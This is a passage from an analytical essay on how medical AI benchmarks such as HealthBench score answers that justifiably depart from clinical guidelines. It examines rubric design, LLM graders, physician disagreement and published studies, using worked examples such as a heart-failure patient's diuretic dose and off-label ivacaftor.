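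Criteria that accept any one item from a list are a problem when the list mixes hard demands with easy ones. Suppose a criterion requires an answer to justify its dose by at least one of the patient's other drugs, her missed doses or her individual circumstances. A stock justification would earn as many points as the discovery that diltiazem caused the swelling. In one set of answers to HealthBench Professional, 52 of 219 "at least one of" criteria were awarded full points because of a single item on the list. That count doesn't separate easy items from hard ones, so it shows that the problem could occur but not how common it is.

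Dixit and Hosseini also had language models look for other flaws in the criteria. One category, "misaligned/rigid", covers criteria with false assumptions or needlessly narrow requirements. The 5-point criterion for raising furosemide would fit this category. GPT-5.4 put 65.4% of HealthBench Professional's criteria in it, and a majority of five models agreed on 55.9%.

These percentages are weak evidence about departures from guidelines. The category also includes faults unrelated to exceptions, and no clinicians checked the labels. The five models often disagreed about which criteria had which flaw, with an average kappa of 0.08 to 0.30 depending on the type of flaw. The researchers tested the effect on scores only for bundling, so nobody knows how many points answers lose because of the supposedly rigid criteria.

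### Ordinal scales

An ordinal scale is another way to give partial credit. The grader chooses one of several ordered levels instead of "met" or "not met". WHBench and Bergamaschi and colleagues' experiment both use this kind of scale.

An ordinal scale would raise the physician's plan's score on the drug classes, since the plan covers two of the four. It would not help with the furosemide, because the two furosemide criteria in the constructed rubric already form a three-level scale: +5 for raising the dose, 0 for leaving it unchanged and −6 for lowering it. Extra levels would distinguish a small reduction from a large one, but any reduction would still score worse than no change.

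A scale from deviation to adherence measures how far an answer is from the guideline, so a careless answer can score the same as a justified departure. How developers define the levels can make a difference. Bergamaschi and colleagues call their top level "adherent / acceptable", and a grader that reads "acceptable" as including sound exceptions could put the physician's plan there. Developers could also apply a scale to the reason instead of the dose, with the lowest level for no reason, a middle level for a general statement and the highest for a fact about the patient that justifies the departure. A stock justification could then earn partial credit.

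### Thresholds

Zheng and colleagues, a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, object to compensatory scoring because an answer can collect points here and there while missing essential steps. Their benchmark has 2,500 cases, each with 30 criteria that all count equally and carry no penalties. An answer gets no credit until it meets 10 of the 30. From then on, its credit rises with each criterion:

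credit = (criteria met − 9) ÷ 21, or 0 if the answer meets fewer than 10

An answer that meets 9 criteria scores 0%, one that meets 10 scores 4.8%, and one that meets 20 scores 52.4%. The benchmark score is the average over all cases.

The researchers based the threshold on physicians' own answers. Physicians responded to 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians graded the responses. The average response met 10.19 criteria, which the researchers rounded to 10. The median was 9, so at least half of the physicians' answers would have received no credit. Zheng and colleagues say the threshold is a reference point for coverage, not a test of whether an answer is safe. That caution is justified, since a physician can give good advice without covering every item on a 30-item list.

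The eleven models in the study met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria on average, but with the threshold they scored only 17.8% to 32.9%. In 2,608 instances (about 9.5%), a model's answer met 8 or 9 criteria and scored zero. Most of the criteria these answers missed were specific to the case. Some may have been short answers that handled an exceptional patient well, but the researchers did not analyse departures from guidelines separately.

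Under this system, a justified departure incurs no deductions and loses only the points for the criteria it fails to meet. In a simple average, each of the 30 criteria is worth 3.3 percentage points. With the threshold, a criterion is worth 4.8 points once an answer has met at least 9 others, and nothing before that. A thorough answer therefore loses somewhat more for each recommendation it rejects than it would in a simple average. A brief answer can drop below the threshold and score the same as one that is wrong about everything.

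The value of a stock justification also depends on the rest of the answer. If it satisfies one criterion, it adds nothing to an answer that has met 7 others, but it lifts an answer that has met 9 others to the threshold of 10, raising its score from no credit to 4.8%. Zheng and colleagues intended the threshold to stop general statements from making up for missing clinical content, and their results suggest it mostly does. Models met 60.2% of the general criteria but only 38.8% of the case-specific ones. In roughly half of the cases, an answer could have reached the threshold on general criteria alone, but only about 1% of the answers that reached it did so without any case-specific content.

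In the constructed rubric, an equivalent threshold would be a third of the points, or just over 8 of the 25. Both versions of the physician's plan would miss it and score zero, so giving real reasons would no longer affect the score. If the rubric also split the 8-point criterion into four, the version with reasons would pass with 10 points, while the version with only a stock sentence would fail with 6. That 4-point difference would come entirely from the points for missed doses, because the rubric would still award nothing for working out that diltiazem caused the swelling.

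## How graders decide whether a criterion is met

The scores in the constructed rubric are based on the assumption that the grader reads every criterion as its writer meant it. In practice, the grader, usually a language model, would give a separate yes-or-no verdict on each line of that table, and physicians often disagree about what the verdict should be.

### One grading call

HealthBench's software calls the grader once for every criterion. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a study of the benchmark's mental health conversations, reprints OpenAI's instructions to the grader in full. The grader receives a single criterion and the conversation, which ends with the answer being graded. It returns a short explanation and a verdict of true or false, and only the verdict affects the score. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a version of 79 HealthBench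 conversations adapted for Japan, also shows the grader how many points the criterion is worth.

If a criterion contains several requirements, the answer must meet all of them. Examples that follow "such as", "for example" or "including" are optional. In OpenAI's illustration, a criterion lists nausea, vomiting and constipation as examples of side effects of iron tablets, and an answer that mentions only cramps still meets it. Such wording can help an answer that departs from guidelines for good reason. If a criterion awarded points for starting "a recommended heart failure drug, such as sacubitril-valsartan", an answer that recommended losartan, as the 87-year-old woman's physician did, could earn them.

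Criteria with negative points describe faults, so a verdict of true means the answer has the fault. The instructions tell the grader to report whether the criterion is met and "not whether the response is good or not". The constructed rubric deducts 6 points for lowering the diuretic despite the swelling. The physician's plan does this, so on a literal reading it loses the points however good the reason is.

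Yet the same instructions add that, for negative criteria, "a good response should be classified as false". A grader that recognised the prescribing cascade could rely on this sentence and withhold the penalty. The sentence seems meant for the usual case, in which a good answer doesn't have the fault. The instructions don't cover a good answer that does what the criterion describes, so two graders could follow them carefully and reach different verdicts.

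Graders have no such latitude with the criterion that awards 5 points for raising the diuretic dose. The physician's plan doesn't raise it, so they can't correctly mark the criterion as met, whatever the explanation.

### What the grader cannot check

The grader can partly check whether the reason for a departure is true. It can see that the woman's list of drugs includes diltiazem, and it could catch an answer that attributed her swollen feet to a drug she does not take. But it has no access to her record, so if the conversation doesn't mention when the swelling began, it cannot tell whether she started diltiazem first. It can judge whether the reason is sufficient only from the medical knowledge it absorbed in training, because the call includes no guideline or reference answer.

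The grader also never sees the rest of the rubric. Hisada and colleagues found contradictory criteria in the original HealthBench, including a case in which stopping a medicine earned 7 points under one criterion and lost 10 under another. They attribute this to several physicians writing criteria that nobody reconciled. A grader could apply both criteria correctly in separate calls, and the answer would lose a net 3 points with no sign of the contradiction.

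A grader that applies a rubric as written will also enforce a criterion that does not fit the user. One of the HealthBench conversations that Hisada and colleagues used, about acute chest pain, was originally in Brazilian Portuguese. When they translated its rubric into Japanese without adapting it, a 9-point criterion still required Brazilian emergency numbers. Eighteen models wrote three answers each, and none of the 54 answers met the criterion. After physicians rewrote it for Japan, 48 of the same answers met it because they gave the Japanese ambulance number, 119. The grader was correct both times. Better graders would not have passed those answers under the original criterion, nor would they pass the physician's plan under a criterion that simply requires more furosemide.

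Verdicts also vary by chance. When the grader in the Japanese study judged the same answers twice against 183 unchanged criteria, 7.3% of the verdicts differed.

### How OpenAI tested its grader

OpenAI uses its language model GPT-4.1 as HealthBench's grader. To test it, the company collected 60,896 judgments from physicians, each stating whether an answer met a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the judgments came from 186 physicians and covered 29,511 combinations of conversation, answer and criterion.

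GPT-4.1 achieved a macro F1 of 0.709. F1 combines two fractions. For the verdict "met", precision is the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that match the physicians', and recall is the share of the physicians' "met" verdicts that the grader also gave:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would be right in 77% of the judgments. But its F1 for "not met" would be 0, which would lower its macro F1 to about 0.44.

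When grading, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another, with agreement ranging from 55% to 75% in both cases. Physicians' macro F1 against one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation.

However, the test used only the 34 consensus criteria, not the conversation-specific ones, which are most likely to name a drug or a dose. A model could accurately judge whether an answer recommends emergency care when needed and still misjudge whether a plan "raises the diuretic for the swelling".

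Hisada and colleagues tested graders on criteria written for particular cases. Two physicians agreed on 75.6% of the 911 items they both judged. The researchers then settled the disagreements to produce a reference set of 997 verdicts. Nine grader configurations scored between 0.795 and 0.851 against this set on a balanced version of F1, compared with 0.756 between the two physicians.

This comparison somewhat favors the graders, because the researchers measured each grader against settled verdicts but measured the physicians against each other before the verdicts were settled. The physicians were also revising the rubrics while they graded. Still, the result suggests that graders can handle specific criteria reasonably well. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, scored highest, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol scored lowest. A capable model might disagree with physicians because it is wrong or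 because they are, and either kind of disagreement lowers its agreement score.

The choice of grader affects scores more than rankings. Flathers and colleagues had three models grade the same answers from 20 models, including the graders themselves. The rankings were nearly identical, with correlations of 0.926 to 0.947, where 1 means the same order. But Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the answers 0.077 above the overall average of 0.524, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them 0.045 below it. Similar rankings are weak evidence that the graders treat justified departures fairly, since all three could apply the same unsuitable criterion in the same way.

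### Why physicians disagree

In 22.5% of the cases in OpenAI's test, the physicians did not all give the same verdict. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to find out why. They began by dividing up the variance in the verdicts, a measure of how much these vary between "met" and "not met":

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| The physician: some are stricter than others | 2.4% |
| The criterion: some are harder to meet than others | 15.8% |
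| The individual case, including chance | 81.8% |

The small share for physicians means strict and lenient graders are not the main problem. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

The 81.8% includes more than disagreement. Part of it reflects ordinary differences between answers, since some meet a criterion and others don't. Another part reflects inconsistency within one physician, who might give a different verdict on another day. No physician judged the same case twice, so the size of that part is unknown. When the researchers analysed disagreement itself, the criterion explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of it, depending on the method. Rewriting a few troublesome general criteria would therefore leave most of the disagreement in place.

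Almost nothing else predicted which cases would divide physicians. No two specialties differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Criteria that call for a value judgement produced slightly more disagreement than factual ones. A statistical model based on features such as answer length did only a little better than chance, and one based on the meaning of the text did no better.

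Missing information was one of the few things that mattered. Physicians had separately labelled many of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained, which allowed Borgohain and Mariathas to compare three groups:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | Baseline |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
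| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds of a split are the share of cases that split divided by the share that do not. The odds are 28.0 ÷ 72.0, or 0.39, for cases with missing context or ambiguous wording, and 13.2 ÷ 86.8, or 0.15, for cases without any uncertainty. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds ratio of 2.55. In a separate set of labels, physicians also split more often when there was too little context (35.3% of cases) than when there was enough (25.8%).

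Surprisingly, real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect on disagreement between physicians. Physicians may still disagree about what to do when the evidence is unclear, because the consensus criteria cover general behaviour, such as whether an answer expresses suitable caution, and two physicians can agree about that while preferring different drugs. A modest effect is also possible, since the plausible range for the odds ratio is 0.82 to 1.25. Missing information explains only a small part of the disagreement, as the uncertainty labels accounted for about 3.4% of its variation.

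### Agreement without accuracy

Kaul and Khurshid raise a more basic objection to OpenAI's test, which is that it compares opinions only with other opinions. They examined 5,105 cases in which GPT-4.1 and two physicians had judged whether an answer was factually accurate:

| Physicians' verdicts | GPT-4.1: accurate | GPT-4.1: not accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Both: accurate | 3,175 | 221 |
| Split | 1,050 | 208 |
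| Both: not accurate | 246 | 205 |

GPT-4.1 does well by the usual standard, since it agrees with physicians slightly more often than they agree with each other. The two physicians gave the same verdict in 3,847 cases, or 75.4%. If one of the two is picked at random in each case, GPT-4.1 matches that physician 78.5% of the time.

GPT-4.1 and both physicians gave the same verdict in 3,380 of 5,105 cases. Kaul and Khurshid assume that this shared verdict was correct and consider the possibilities for the other 1,725 cases. If GPT-4.1 was wrong in all of them, its accuracy is 66.2% (3,380 ÷ 5,105) and the physicians' is about 88%. If it was right in all of them, its accuracy is 100% and the physicians' is 78.5%. The counts in the table would be the same either way, so they can't be used to determine which is closer to the truth.

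Both scenarios are extreme. Two physicians who independently contradict the model will often be right, but the model is very unlikely to have been wrong in all 1,258 splits. Even if physicians are always right when they agree with each other, GPT-4.1's accuracy could be anywhere from 66.2% to 90.9%, depending on how many of the splits it judged correctly. More judgments of the same kind would not narrow this range much, because 91.2% of the judgments in the whole test come from cases with exactly two physicians, so a disagreement usually leaves one vote on each side and no majority.

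Accuracy could also be below 66.2%, since both physicians and the model can make the same mistake. This matters for answers that depart from guidelines, because physicians and language models learn from many of the same documents. If an answer contains a true statement that contradicts a familiar guideline, all three might mark it as an error, and the case would count as perfect agreement.

The table also shows that GPT-4.1 is lenient. It accepted the answer in 246 (54.5%) of the 451 cases where both physicians found it inaccurate, and rejected the answer in only 6.5% of the cases where both found it accurate. A lenient grader will seldom deduct points for factual accuracy when a departure is justified, but it may also accept a departure whose reason is false, such as blaming diltiazem for swelling that began before the patient took it.

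Two graders can reach the same verdict for different reasons. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether answers to patients' questions left out anything important. When a model and the clinicians both judged an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases. In one example from pregnancy care, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the model flagged missing warnings about conditions such as pre-eclampsia.

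That study gave the models broad rating scales, which leave more room for interpretation than a HealthBench criterion does. The "clinician" verdicts for its HealthBench conversations also came from GPT-4.1 applying physicians' criteria. The 24.6% is therefore not an estimate for HealthBench's own grader. But it does show why a matching verdict is weak evidence of sound grading when an answer justifiably departs from a guideline, since the advice is right because of the reason behind it. A grader might approve of less furosemide for the 87-year-old woman merely because she is frail. Its verdict would match her physician's even though it missed the side effect, and it might then approve the same reduction for a frail patient who needs the drug.

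### Borderline answers and missing details

Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagree most about answers of middling quality, measured by the share of physicians' verdicts that were favourable. Physicians split in 1.9% of cases where more than 94% of the verdicts were favourable, but in 38.5% of cases where fewer than half were. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because nearly unanimous approval leaves little room for a split. A weaker effect remained when they left the case in question out of the quality measure.

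A justified departure from guidelines may often be a borderline answer of this kind, because it contradicts what most physicians would expect and they may disagree about whether the reason for it is sufficient. This is an inference, since OpenAI's data do not label answers that depart from guidelines, and some departures may be so clearly right that nobody objects. If the inference holds, OpenAI's test is least informative about the grader on these answers, because when two physicians disagree, the grader agrees with one of them whichever verdict it gives.

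Missing context is likely to cause more trouble in grading departures than in grading standard advice. Standard advice suits most patients with a condition, so a physician can usually judge it with little further information. Whether a departure is appropriate can depend on a single detail. Suppose the conversation mentions the woman's diltiazem and her swollen feet but not which came first. One physician might assume that the drug caused the swelling and accept a lower dose of furosemide. Another might assume that heart failure caused it and consider the same advice dangerous.

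The conversation's writer can fix this by adding the date when the swelling began. That would settle whether the reason is true, though physicians could still disagree about whether it is sufficient. For existing conversations, the grader has to fill in the missing information as the physicians did, and it must return true or false, with no option for "cannot tell". It can mention the missing date in its explanation, but the explanation does not affect the score.

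When a clinician has left out the date, a careful answer might advise lowering the furosemide if the swelling began after the diltiazem, and otherwise considering raising it. This may be the safest advice, but if the criterion is only that the answer lowers the dose, a grader could defend marking it either met or not met.

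## Evidence that sound departures are marked wrong

The constructed rubric for the woman with heart failure showed that a grader can follow a rubric correctly and still score a sound departure below the guideline plan. A fairly simple experiment could measure how often this happens with real rubrics.

### What a direct test would look like

Researchers would start with patients for whom specialists agree that the standard recommendation was wrong. The conversation would have to include the fact that made it wrong, since otherwise no answer could justify a departure. For each patient, the researchers would write two answers, one that follows the guideline and one that departs from it and explains why. The answers should match in length and side topics, because many criteria reward completeness and a longer answer could score higher for reasons unrelated to the departure.

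Physicians who had seen neither answer would write the rubric, and the usual grader would use it to score both answers. Specialists who knew the case and had the full record would compare the same two answers without seeing the scores. The main result would be the share of pairs in which the specialists preferred the answer that departed from the guideline but the guideline answer scored higher on the rubric.

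A second version of each case would serve as a control. The researchers would change only the deciding fact, for example by stating that the woman's feet had swollen in the same way before she took diltiazem, and a new group of physicians would write a rubric for the altered case. The guideline answer should then score higher than the departure. If it scored higher in both versions, the rubrics would be giving credit for the standard recommendation whether or not it suited the patient.

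A limited search of recent preprints found no such study, though one may exist. The evidence that follows is therefore indirect.

*When Cases Get Rare* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such evidence. Its benchmark, OGCaReBench, has 639 questions based on published case reports about patients whose care went beyond standard guidelines. The language model GPT-5.2 extracted from each report the patient's history, the obstacles to standard procedures, and the unusual step that made the case worth publishing. Each question presents the history and the obstacles and asks what to do next. Eight physicians rated the questions and answers, and the researchers kept only those rated 4 or 5 out of 5. GPT-5.2 answered 56% correctly without help and up to 82% when given relevant medical articles.

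OGCaReBench shows that a benchmark can reward advice that goes beyond guidelines, but it doesn't compare a sound departure with a guideline answer on a physician's rubric. Its questions also state what rules out the standard options, so a model doesn't have to work this out. The grader, again GPT-5.2, accepts only one main procedure. An answer that recommends a different one fails, even if that procedure is also sound or the answer mentions the expected one as a second choice.

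In CPGBench, by contrast, Tan and colleagues tell the grader to fail answers that contradict the guideline, so even sound departures are marked wrong.

### The ivacaftor demonstration

A benchmark can also contain a wrong answer because its developers checked the answer against an incomplete document. Kaul and Khurshid demonstrate this with the checks used for RxQA, a multiple-choice test about medicines. Palepu and colleagues generated RxQA's questions automatically from official US drug labels. A language model then checked the proposed answers against the label, and pharmacists revised the questions that passed. Kaul and Khurshid tested the two automatic checks of correctness, without the pharmacists' revisions.

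Their question comes from a case report by Tang and colleagues (2022) about a 28-year-old woman with a rare metabolic disorder. She had nine hospital admissions in a year for acute pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. She didn't drink alcohol and had no family history of pancreatitis. Genetic tests found a variant of unknown significance in one copy of her CFTR gene. Faults in this gene cause cystic fibrosis. She had not been diagnosed with that disease, and she declined the tests that might have shown whether she had it.

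Her physicians gave her ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug that acts on faulty CFTR proteins. This use was off-label, meaning the regulator had not approved it. Some low-certainty evidence links perhaps 30% to 40% of unexplained pancreatitis to CFTR problems, and her pancreatitis resolved completely.

Kaul and Khurshid turned the case into a question about how useful ivacaftor would be for her pancreatitis. The options were "contraindicated", "effective, with high certainty", "effective, with low certainty" and "ineffective". They regard the third as correct. They then gave the question to Gemini 1.5 Flash, the Google model that Palepu and colleagues had used, in four ways:

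| Documents supplied | Patient | Task | Gemini's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug label | The woman | Confirm that "ineffective" is correct | Confirmed it |
| Drug label | The woman | Check whether any other option is also correct | Found none |
| Drug label and case report | The woman, presented as a different patient from the one in the report | Answer the question | "Effective, with low certainty" |
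| Drug label and case report | An invented man whose pancreatitis seems to come from alcohol | Answer the question | "Ineffective" |

The wrong answer passed both RxQA checks, shown in the first two rows. Gemini's answer was that ivacaftor would not work, on the grounds that the label did not list the woman's variant as responsive and that her pancreatitis was unrelated to cystic fibrosis. But the label sets legal limits on how a manufacturer may market the drug, and it doesn't cover off-label use. Kaul and Khurshid cite an estimate that such use makes up 30% to 80% of all medication use in some fields.

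The other two rows address possible objections. Gemini did not reject ivacaftor after reading the case report, so the weakness of single-case evidence does not explain why it rejected the drug elsewhere. It also did not recommend ivacaftor for the man, who had drunk heavily for more than 15 years and had a normal CFTR gene, so it was not accepting every document that praised the drug. Two newer Gemini models gave the same answers in all four tests.

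Kaul and Khurshid also repeated the two checks with a drug that combines ivacaftor with two others. Its label does list the woman's variant as responsive in laboratory tests, but Gemini still confirmed that the combination was "ineffective". They call this only a likely error because the evidence for the combination is less certain.

The comparison is weakened because the prompts' wording changed along with the documents. Both checks presented "ineffective" as the correct answer, while the later prompts suggested no answer. Language models tend to agree with what a user proposes, which may explain some of the difference. Researchers could test this by supplying only the label and proposing "effective, with low certainty". The case report also describes this same patient, so supplying it nearly provided the answer.

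The medical facts are uncertain too. One patient's recovery isn't proof that ivacaftor caused it, although the end of the attacks after nine admissions in a year suggests that it did. Kaul and Khurshid acknowledge the uncertainty in their examples. They reply that to expose the flaw they needed a case in which published evidence contradicted the label and the model had not learned of that evidence, and that such cases are hard to find.

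The demonstration tests answer keys, not physician-written rubrics. A physician writing criteria for this woman might well know about off-label use, and RxQA's pharmacists might have caught the error, though TreatmentPC, another benchmark built from drug labels, has no pharmacist review. The result matters more for proposals to generate criteria automatically from authoritative documents. A system that treats a treatment's absence from a document as evidence against it could write a criterion that penalises a justified departure but appears to have a reliable source.

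Graders are unlikely to correct such an error later. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) identifies 20 model answers that involved a valid alternative interpretation of an exam question. Model graders tended to reject answers that did not match the key and to accept answers that contained the expected information, even when other parts had significant defects. The 20 answers involved different readings of a question rather than departures from guidelines, but the same kind of grader would judge a justified departure from an answer key.

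### Guideline questions and case reports in cancer care

*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that models did much worse on unusual patients than on guideline questions, which might suggest that they seldom make justified departures. The study's Oncology Decision Boundary Benchmark (ODBB) has two parts. One takes its questions from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), a US alliance of cancer centres. The other uses published case reports of advanced colorectal cancer. A program with fixed rules, rather than a language model, scores the answers. The study tested nine models released between June 2025 and April 2026.

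| | Guideline items | Case-report items |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 1,586 | 419 |
| Reference answer | What the guideline recommends next | The treatment that the patient received |
| Correct answers, best model | 37.2% | 33.8% |
| Items that no model solved | 567 (35.7%) | 278 (66.3%) |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the case reports test whether a model can depart from consensus when a patient's circumstances call for it. But they rightly warn that a wrong answer shows only that the model did not reproduce the treating physician's decision.

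The reference answer for each case is what one physician or team did. Each report had to state the outcome, but the outcome didn't have to be good. Treatment-resistant illness and unusual or experimental care are more common in case reports than in ordinary practice, because journals have less reason to publish routine cases. Even so, the treatment often matched the guideline. An unsolved item may therefore involve a sound departure, a poor one or none. A model could also fail an item by recommending better treatment than the patient received.

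The scoring is also strict. An answer counts as correct only if its drug names reach an F1 of at least 0.67, it has the right treatment aim, and it includes no drug that the reference rules out. Suppose a patient received fluorouracil and a second drug, and a model recommends the same second drug with capecitabine, which is in the same class as fluorouracil. Only one of the two names matches, so precision and recall are both 1/2, F1 is 0.5, and the answer is marked wrong. Zhang and colleagues also calculated looser scores that accept drugs of the same class, but the main result uses exact names.

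Two oncologists checked the reference answers for 80 of the 845 items that no model had solved, and both judged the reference answer wrong for only two. This supports the figure for guideline items but provides little evidence about the case reports, which supplied only three of the 80 items.

In a separate check, two other oncologists agreed with the program in 93.1% of 245 judgments. They were instructed to compare each answer with the reference, not to question the reference, so they could have agreed with the program even when it rejected a sound alternative. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the program may sometimes mark a new but correct answer as wrong.

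They also see support in the rankings for the idea that handling exceptions is a separate skill from following guidelines. GLM-5, a Chinese open model, ranked third of nine models on guideline items and last on case reports. But no other model moved more than two places, and the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.57. Models that match guidelines well also tend to match case reports well, which would be surprising if following guidelines and handling exceptions were opposing habits.

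### Advice that is standard in one country and a departure in another

Guidelines differ between countries, so a rubric based on one country's guidelines can mark another country's standard care as a departure. In *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts in HealthBench before its Japanese version appeared. They machine-translated all 5,000 conversations into Japanese, then asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge how well each conversation and its criteria suited Japan.

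Gemini classified 4,106 of the conversations as directly applicable in Japan, but only 1,956 of the criteria entries. It classified another 2,855 criteria entries as needing adjustment and 189 as inapplicable. Hisada and colleagues conclude that more than 60% of the criteria need to change or cannot be used in Japan.

That is probably an overstatement. The three groups add up to 5,000, the number of conversations, while HealthBench has more than 48,000 different criteria. Gemini also received each conversation with its full set of criteria, so it seems to have given each rubric a single label. One unsuitable criterion among eleven could have been enough to mark the whole rubric as needing adjustment. No Japanese clinician checked the labels.

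The study also has no separate count of criteria that contradict Japanese guidelines. The group that needs adjustment includes foreign crisis hotlines and diseases that are rare in Japan, as well as differences in treatment. The 189 inapplicable entries mix clinical conflicts with legal and administrative ones.

One inapplicable rubric is for a conversation with a patient who has scalp psoriasis and can't afford to return to the clinic. It checks whether the answer distinguishes short unsupervised use of clobetasol, a very strong steroid, from longer use under a dermatologist. According to Gemini, advising up to ten nights of unsupervised use would be inappropriate in Japan, where the drug requires a prescription. An answer that told a Japanese patient not to use it without a doctor would follow local practice but could lose points.

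Another example shows how hard it can be to tell why an answer lost points. A user who had just been diagnosed with type 2 diabetes asked what to eat. GPT-4.1 suggested lean meat, fish, tofu and natto, a dish of fermented soybeans. The criterion called for more protein to keep the user feeling full, with examples such as tempeh, cottage cheese and Greek yogurt. The grader rejected the answer partly because these foods were missing, which is a poor reason to penalise advice for someone in Japan. Its other reason was that the answer recommended only "an appropriate amount" of protein and did not mention fullness, which would be a fair objection in any country if the criterion is medically right.

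GPT-4.1 scored 0.446 overall in Japanese, compared with the 0.479 that OpenAI reported in English. Among the themes, global health had the largest drop, from 0.398 to 0.338. Unsuitable criteria may explain part of the difference, but machine translation, weaker answers in Japanese, or the grader's difficulty in applying English criteria to Japanese text could also have contributed. Comparing scores on the rubrics that Gemini classified as applicable with scores on the others would have helped separate these causes.

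A patient's country can justify a departure from guidelines, as can a drug side effect such as foot swelling from diltiazem. Country differences are easier to handle because they affect many patients in the same way. Developers can write one Japanese rubric and reuse it, as the corrected ambulance number in the later study showed, but they can't write a separate rubric for every patient with a side effect.

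### Whether most departures are mistakes

A defender of strict rubrics could reply that these examples are rare. If most of a language model's departures from guidelines are mistakes, a rubric that penalises every departure will usually grade them correctly. Graders also won't have to judge whether the reason for a departure is sufficient.

Some evidence suggests that departures from guidelines are often errors. Even the best model in CPGBench often failed to give the recommended advice. Most of those departures were probably errors, since the recommendation was meant to apply in every conversation. In ODBB, about 84% of guideline items require a model to ask for more information before acting. Two of the nine models recommended treatment too early on about a fifth of all guideline items, which a physician would have little reason to approve.

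Whether the reply succeeds depends on a base rate, the share of a model's departures that are justified. It also depends on how accurately a grader could tell sound departures from unsound ones. Suppose a grader that examines each reason is wrong 20% of the time, for both sound and unsound departures. The number of errors per 100 departures would be:

| Share of departures that are justified | Reject every departure | Accept every departure | Examine each reason |
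|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 95 | 20 |
| 20% | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 20 |

When only 5% of departures are justified, rejecting all of them produces far fewer errors than examining the reason for each. Examining reasons produces fewer errors only when more than 20% are justified. If accepting a bad departure does four times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the break-even point rises to 50%. A rubric that rejects every departure is therefore reasonable under some conditions, and a few striking cases are not enough to show otherwise.

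The relevant base rate is how often departures from guidelines are sound, not how often clinicians depart from them. In the experiment by Bergamaschi and colleagues, half of the physicians' unaided plans fell short of the top rating, the only one counted as adherent, so that half includes minor deviations. The figure also doesn't show how many deviations had a good reason. Even a reliable figure for physicians might not apply to a language model, which makes different mistakes and often knows less about the patient.

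To measure the right base rate, researchers would collect a model's answers to realistic questions and pick out those that contradict an applicable guideline. Specialists with access to the patients' records would then judge whether the model's reason for each departure was true and sufficient. If 10% of 200 such departures were sound, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 10% from the 20% break-even point in the table, although disagreements between specialists would add uncertainty.

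The result would hold only for that model and that kind of question. Suppose a model departs from guidelines 100 times, and 10 of the departures are justified. A rubric that penalises every departure grades 90% of them correctly. If a newer model makes the same 10 justified departures but only 10 mistaken ones, the rubric grades half of them correctly. The case for penalising every departure weakens as models make fewer mistaken ones.

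A strict rubric can also rank two models in the wrong order even when most departures are mistakes. Suppose that two models each make 50 mistaken departures in 1,000 cases. In 20 other cases, the first model is right to depart from the guideline, while the second follows it and gives unsuitable advice. The first model gives bad advice 50 times and the second 70 times, but under the rubric the first has 70 errors and the second has 50.

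Real rubrics are less strict than this. Some criteria allow for exceptions, and 28 criteria in HealthBench Professional seem to contradict a guideline. The base rate therefore does not measure how often physicians' rubrics reject a sound departure, but the direct test would.

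## Whether a stock justification earns credit

Examining the reason for each departure helps only if the grader can tell a real reason from a stock justification. That depends first on what the criterion requires the grader to check.

### Three checks on a stated reason

A grader could check that an answer gives a reason, that the reason is true of this patient, and that it is sufficient to change the decision. Suppose four answers all lower the 87-year-old woman's furosemide, each for a different reason. The conversation mentions her vitamin D deficiency and a high blood pressure reading, and it makes clear that her feet swelled only after she started diltiazem. Three constructed criteria would treat the answers differently:

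| Reason in the answer | "Gives a reason for the lower dose" | "Supports the lower dose with a fact that the conversation confirms" | "Supports the lower dose with a confirmed fact that is enough to justify it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment should take individual circumstances into account | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Her blood pressure is too low | Met | Not met | Not met |
| She has a vitamin D deficiency | Met | Met | Not met |
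| Her feet swelled after she started diltiazem, which can cause swelling | Met | Met | Met |

The criterion "Gives a reason for the lower dose" tests only whether a reason is present, so a stock justification earns as much credit as discovering the side effect. The +3 line in the constructed rubric for this patient has the same weakness.

Requiring a confirmed fact rules out both the stock sentence and the false claim about blood pressure. If the conversation gave no blood pressure reading, HealthBench's grader would have no basis for a verdict but would still have to return one. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) describes it as an open question whether model graders recognise such situations and abstain.

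A physician can make the criterion much easier to grade by deciding in advance which fact justifies the lower furosemide dose and writing it in, as in "attributes the swelling to diltiazem." But an answer that recommended the lower dose because of the woman's low potassium, also a sound reason, would then earn no credit.

Many rubrics have no criterion about the reason an answer gives, so a false reason lowers the score only if another criterion happens to cover it.

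### How often rubrics catch an inserted error

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often rubrics catch false statements in medical answers. The University of Oxford team had OpenAI's o3 answer questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench. They then made a second version of each answer containing one error and scored both versions with the benchmark's own rubric.

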